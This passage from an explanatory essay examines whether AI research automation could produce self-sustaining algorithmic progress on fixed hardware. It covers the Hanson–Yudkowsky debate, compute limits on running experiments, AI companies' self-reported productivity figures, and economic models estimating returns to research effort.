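Robin Hanson explained that algorithms keep pace with hardware because better hardware leads to better algorithms. If so, he argued, AI algorithms that improve themselves are less likely to make huge gains.

What past algorithmic progress implies for AI research on a fixed stock of chips depends on why faster hardware helped. If it helped people run more experiments, a large AI workforce would soon run short of chips for testing its ideas. If it helped mainly by letting people solve bigger problems, AI researchers could still discover better algorithms, but those algorithms would be less useful at a fixed scale.

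Hanson also had doubts unrelated to hardware. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints a 2008 exchange in which he discussed Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the computer mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The team was far ahead of its time, but its tools didn't seem to make it dramatically more productive, even at improving the tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

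The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the most important factor is how quickly a project's output improves the project itself, and that Engelbart's team failed to take off because this feedback was too slow. AI systems that do the research would have a much more direct feedback loop, and they could run in large enough numbers to form a community of their own. But researchers often need large tests to confirm small insights. For example, it took 60,000 chess games to confirm a tiny improvement to the chess program Stockfish. Adding AI researchers wouldn't add processors to run such tests.

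Choosing experiments better could partly make up for a shortage of compute. Suppose one experiment in 20 leads to an improvement. If AI systems predicted results well enough to raise this to one in five, they would get four times as many improvements from the same chips. If every experiment succeeded, they would get 20 times as many. Exceeding that limit would require ideas with larger benefits, or enough confidence to adopt some ideas without testing them.

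AI researchers could also run smaller experiments, a possibility Whitfill and Wu include in their second version. If an experiment a thousand times smaller than a frontier training run can predict the full-sized result, the company can run 1,000 times as many on the same chips. A one-time gain wouldn't change whether progress accelerates indefinitely, but AI systems that kept getting better at predicting from small experiments would keep reducing the limit that the fixed stock of chips places on progress. The main obstacle is that the benefits of some methods, such as Chinchilla's rule, hardly show in small runs.

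Some advances in Barnett's catalogue, such as faster ways of doing the same calculation, need hardly any compute for experiments. AI systems can already find improvements like these, as well as mathematical proofs. Whitfill and Wu note that DeepMind's AlphaEvolve cut language model training time by 1 percent. But this kind of work can reach a limit quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example that code already running at half of a chip's maximum speed can be made at most twice as fast.

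Better algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips if those experiments can stay at a fixed level of capability. But if researchers need to test ideas on models near the frontier, the company can still run only as many experiments as before, because a better algorithm improves the frontier model and the experimental one by the same factor.

### What AI companies report about their own research

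By 2026, AI companies had begun to publish their own measurements of how much of their research is done by AI systems. Nobody outside the companies has fully checked these figures.

According to Tadepalli, Anthropic sorted its model development work into 378 task categories, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated it. The company published only overall shares, so outsiders can't tell which kinds of research humans still did.

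*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects several other self-reported figures. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made better research decisions than humans 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI says the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months.

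OpenAI's figure suggests that a company with a fixed stock of chips would face a tradeoff, because running AI researchers takes compute that the company could otherwise use for experiments. The companies in these reports were still adding chips quickly, so they could expand both.

Staff estimates of their own productivity are harder to interpret because people may misjudge it badly. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey estimated 1.4 to 2 times. An earlier controlled study by METR found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down. The tools have improved a lot since then, but nobody has published a comparable test for AI research as a whole.

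### How strong the feedback has to be

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, uses these reports to estimate roughly whether AI progress is already self-sustaining, meaning that AI systems alone could keep speeding it up with no growth in chips or human researchers.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points, so a one-point gain takes roughly 15 percent more effective compute. They also estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which puts the returns to research effort at 1. For the feedback to sustain itself, each one-point gain must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15 percent.

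Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best score rose by 16 points. If AI made researchers four times as productive over that period, their productivity rose about 9 percent per point, compounded. It would have had to rise roughly tenfold to reach the threshold for self-sustaining feedback. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback is probably not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

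The true figure may be lower still, because when compute is fixed, research output rises by less than researchers' productivity does. If labour and compute have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 1, a 4-fold increase in labour productivity doubles research output, which is about 4 percent per point. However, an average over more than a year could hide a recent acceleration, since newer models have helped researchers much more than early ones did.

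Unlike estimates based only on the number of researchers, this calculation counts growing research compute as an input. But it assumes that better algorithms raise capability exactly as much as extra training compute does. If many algorithmic advances need larger training runs to be useful, the threshold on fixed hardware would be higher than 15 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 per 1 percent improvement, according to interviews, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run, so it is only suggestive.

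One reason for such a plateau is that AI may help with only part of a problem. Suppose a training program spends half its time on calculations that AI can improve and half on ones it can't. Even if AI made the first half instantaneous, the program would run only twice as fast. Progress might accelerate for a while and then slow down until AI learned to improve the other half.

### More tasks and cheaper AI labour

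In Tadepalli's model, AI could increase research output by improving in capability, the share of research tasks it can do, or in efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve quickly enough.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people become the bottleneck. With an elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks, the value Tadepalli uses, unlimited AI labour could raise research output at most about 6-fold if AI could do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90 percent of them. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

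Tadepalli estimates how fast capability is growing from METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and from the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests. Tadepalli assumes that research tasks have a similar mix of lengths, which implies that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. Growing compute caused some of the past increase in time horizons, so Tadepalli counts only the 46 percent that Whitfill and colleagues attribute to algorithms. This gives returns to research effort of 3.45 for capability, above the required value of 1.

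The result for efficiency is much less clear. Tadepalli combines four estimates of progress and finds that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. This gives returns of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations with different assumptions. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges were chosen to cover published estimates that are unreliable.

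The pace of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined, and it is also the input for which the frozen-hardware question matters most. If efficiency grew only at the small-run rate of about 1.5-fold a year once compute stopped growing, the returns for efficiency would be about 0.47, and progress would slow. One of Tadepalli's four sources counts only advances that help equally at every scale. Using that source's estimate alone, the returns would be about 0.1.

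These lower figures are for the cost of training a model, but Tadepalli is mainly interested in the cost of running one, which determines how many AI researchers a company can afford. The estimated fall in running costs is faster, at about 3.2-fold a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. This estimate comes from the prices of a small group of open models between April 2024 and November 2025, when companies could still train small models on the outputs of ever larger ones. It is unknown how much of that saving would continue on fixed hardware.

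Tadepalli's model also omits the compute used in experiments. An AI researcher in the model needs chips to think but not to test an idea, so the 49 percent figure leaves out the limit on experiments, which is the most important limit for the frozen-hardware question. It also leaves out the possibility that AI systems become better than any human at choosing what to test, which might make that limit less important.

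To measure how much experiments limit progress, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, or ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers or twice as much compute. But doubling is too small a change to reveal much. With equal weights and fixed compute, twice the labour raises output 1.33-fold if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and 1.46-fold if it is 2, a difference that a manager could hardly judge. With 1,000 times the labour, output rises 2-fold and 266-fold respectively. A company could test an increase that large by assigning 1,000 times as many AI agents to a problem while keeping the compute for their experiments fixed, though it could not hire that many people.
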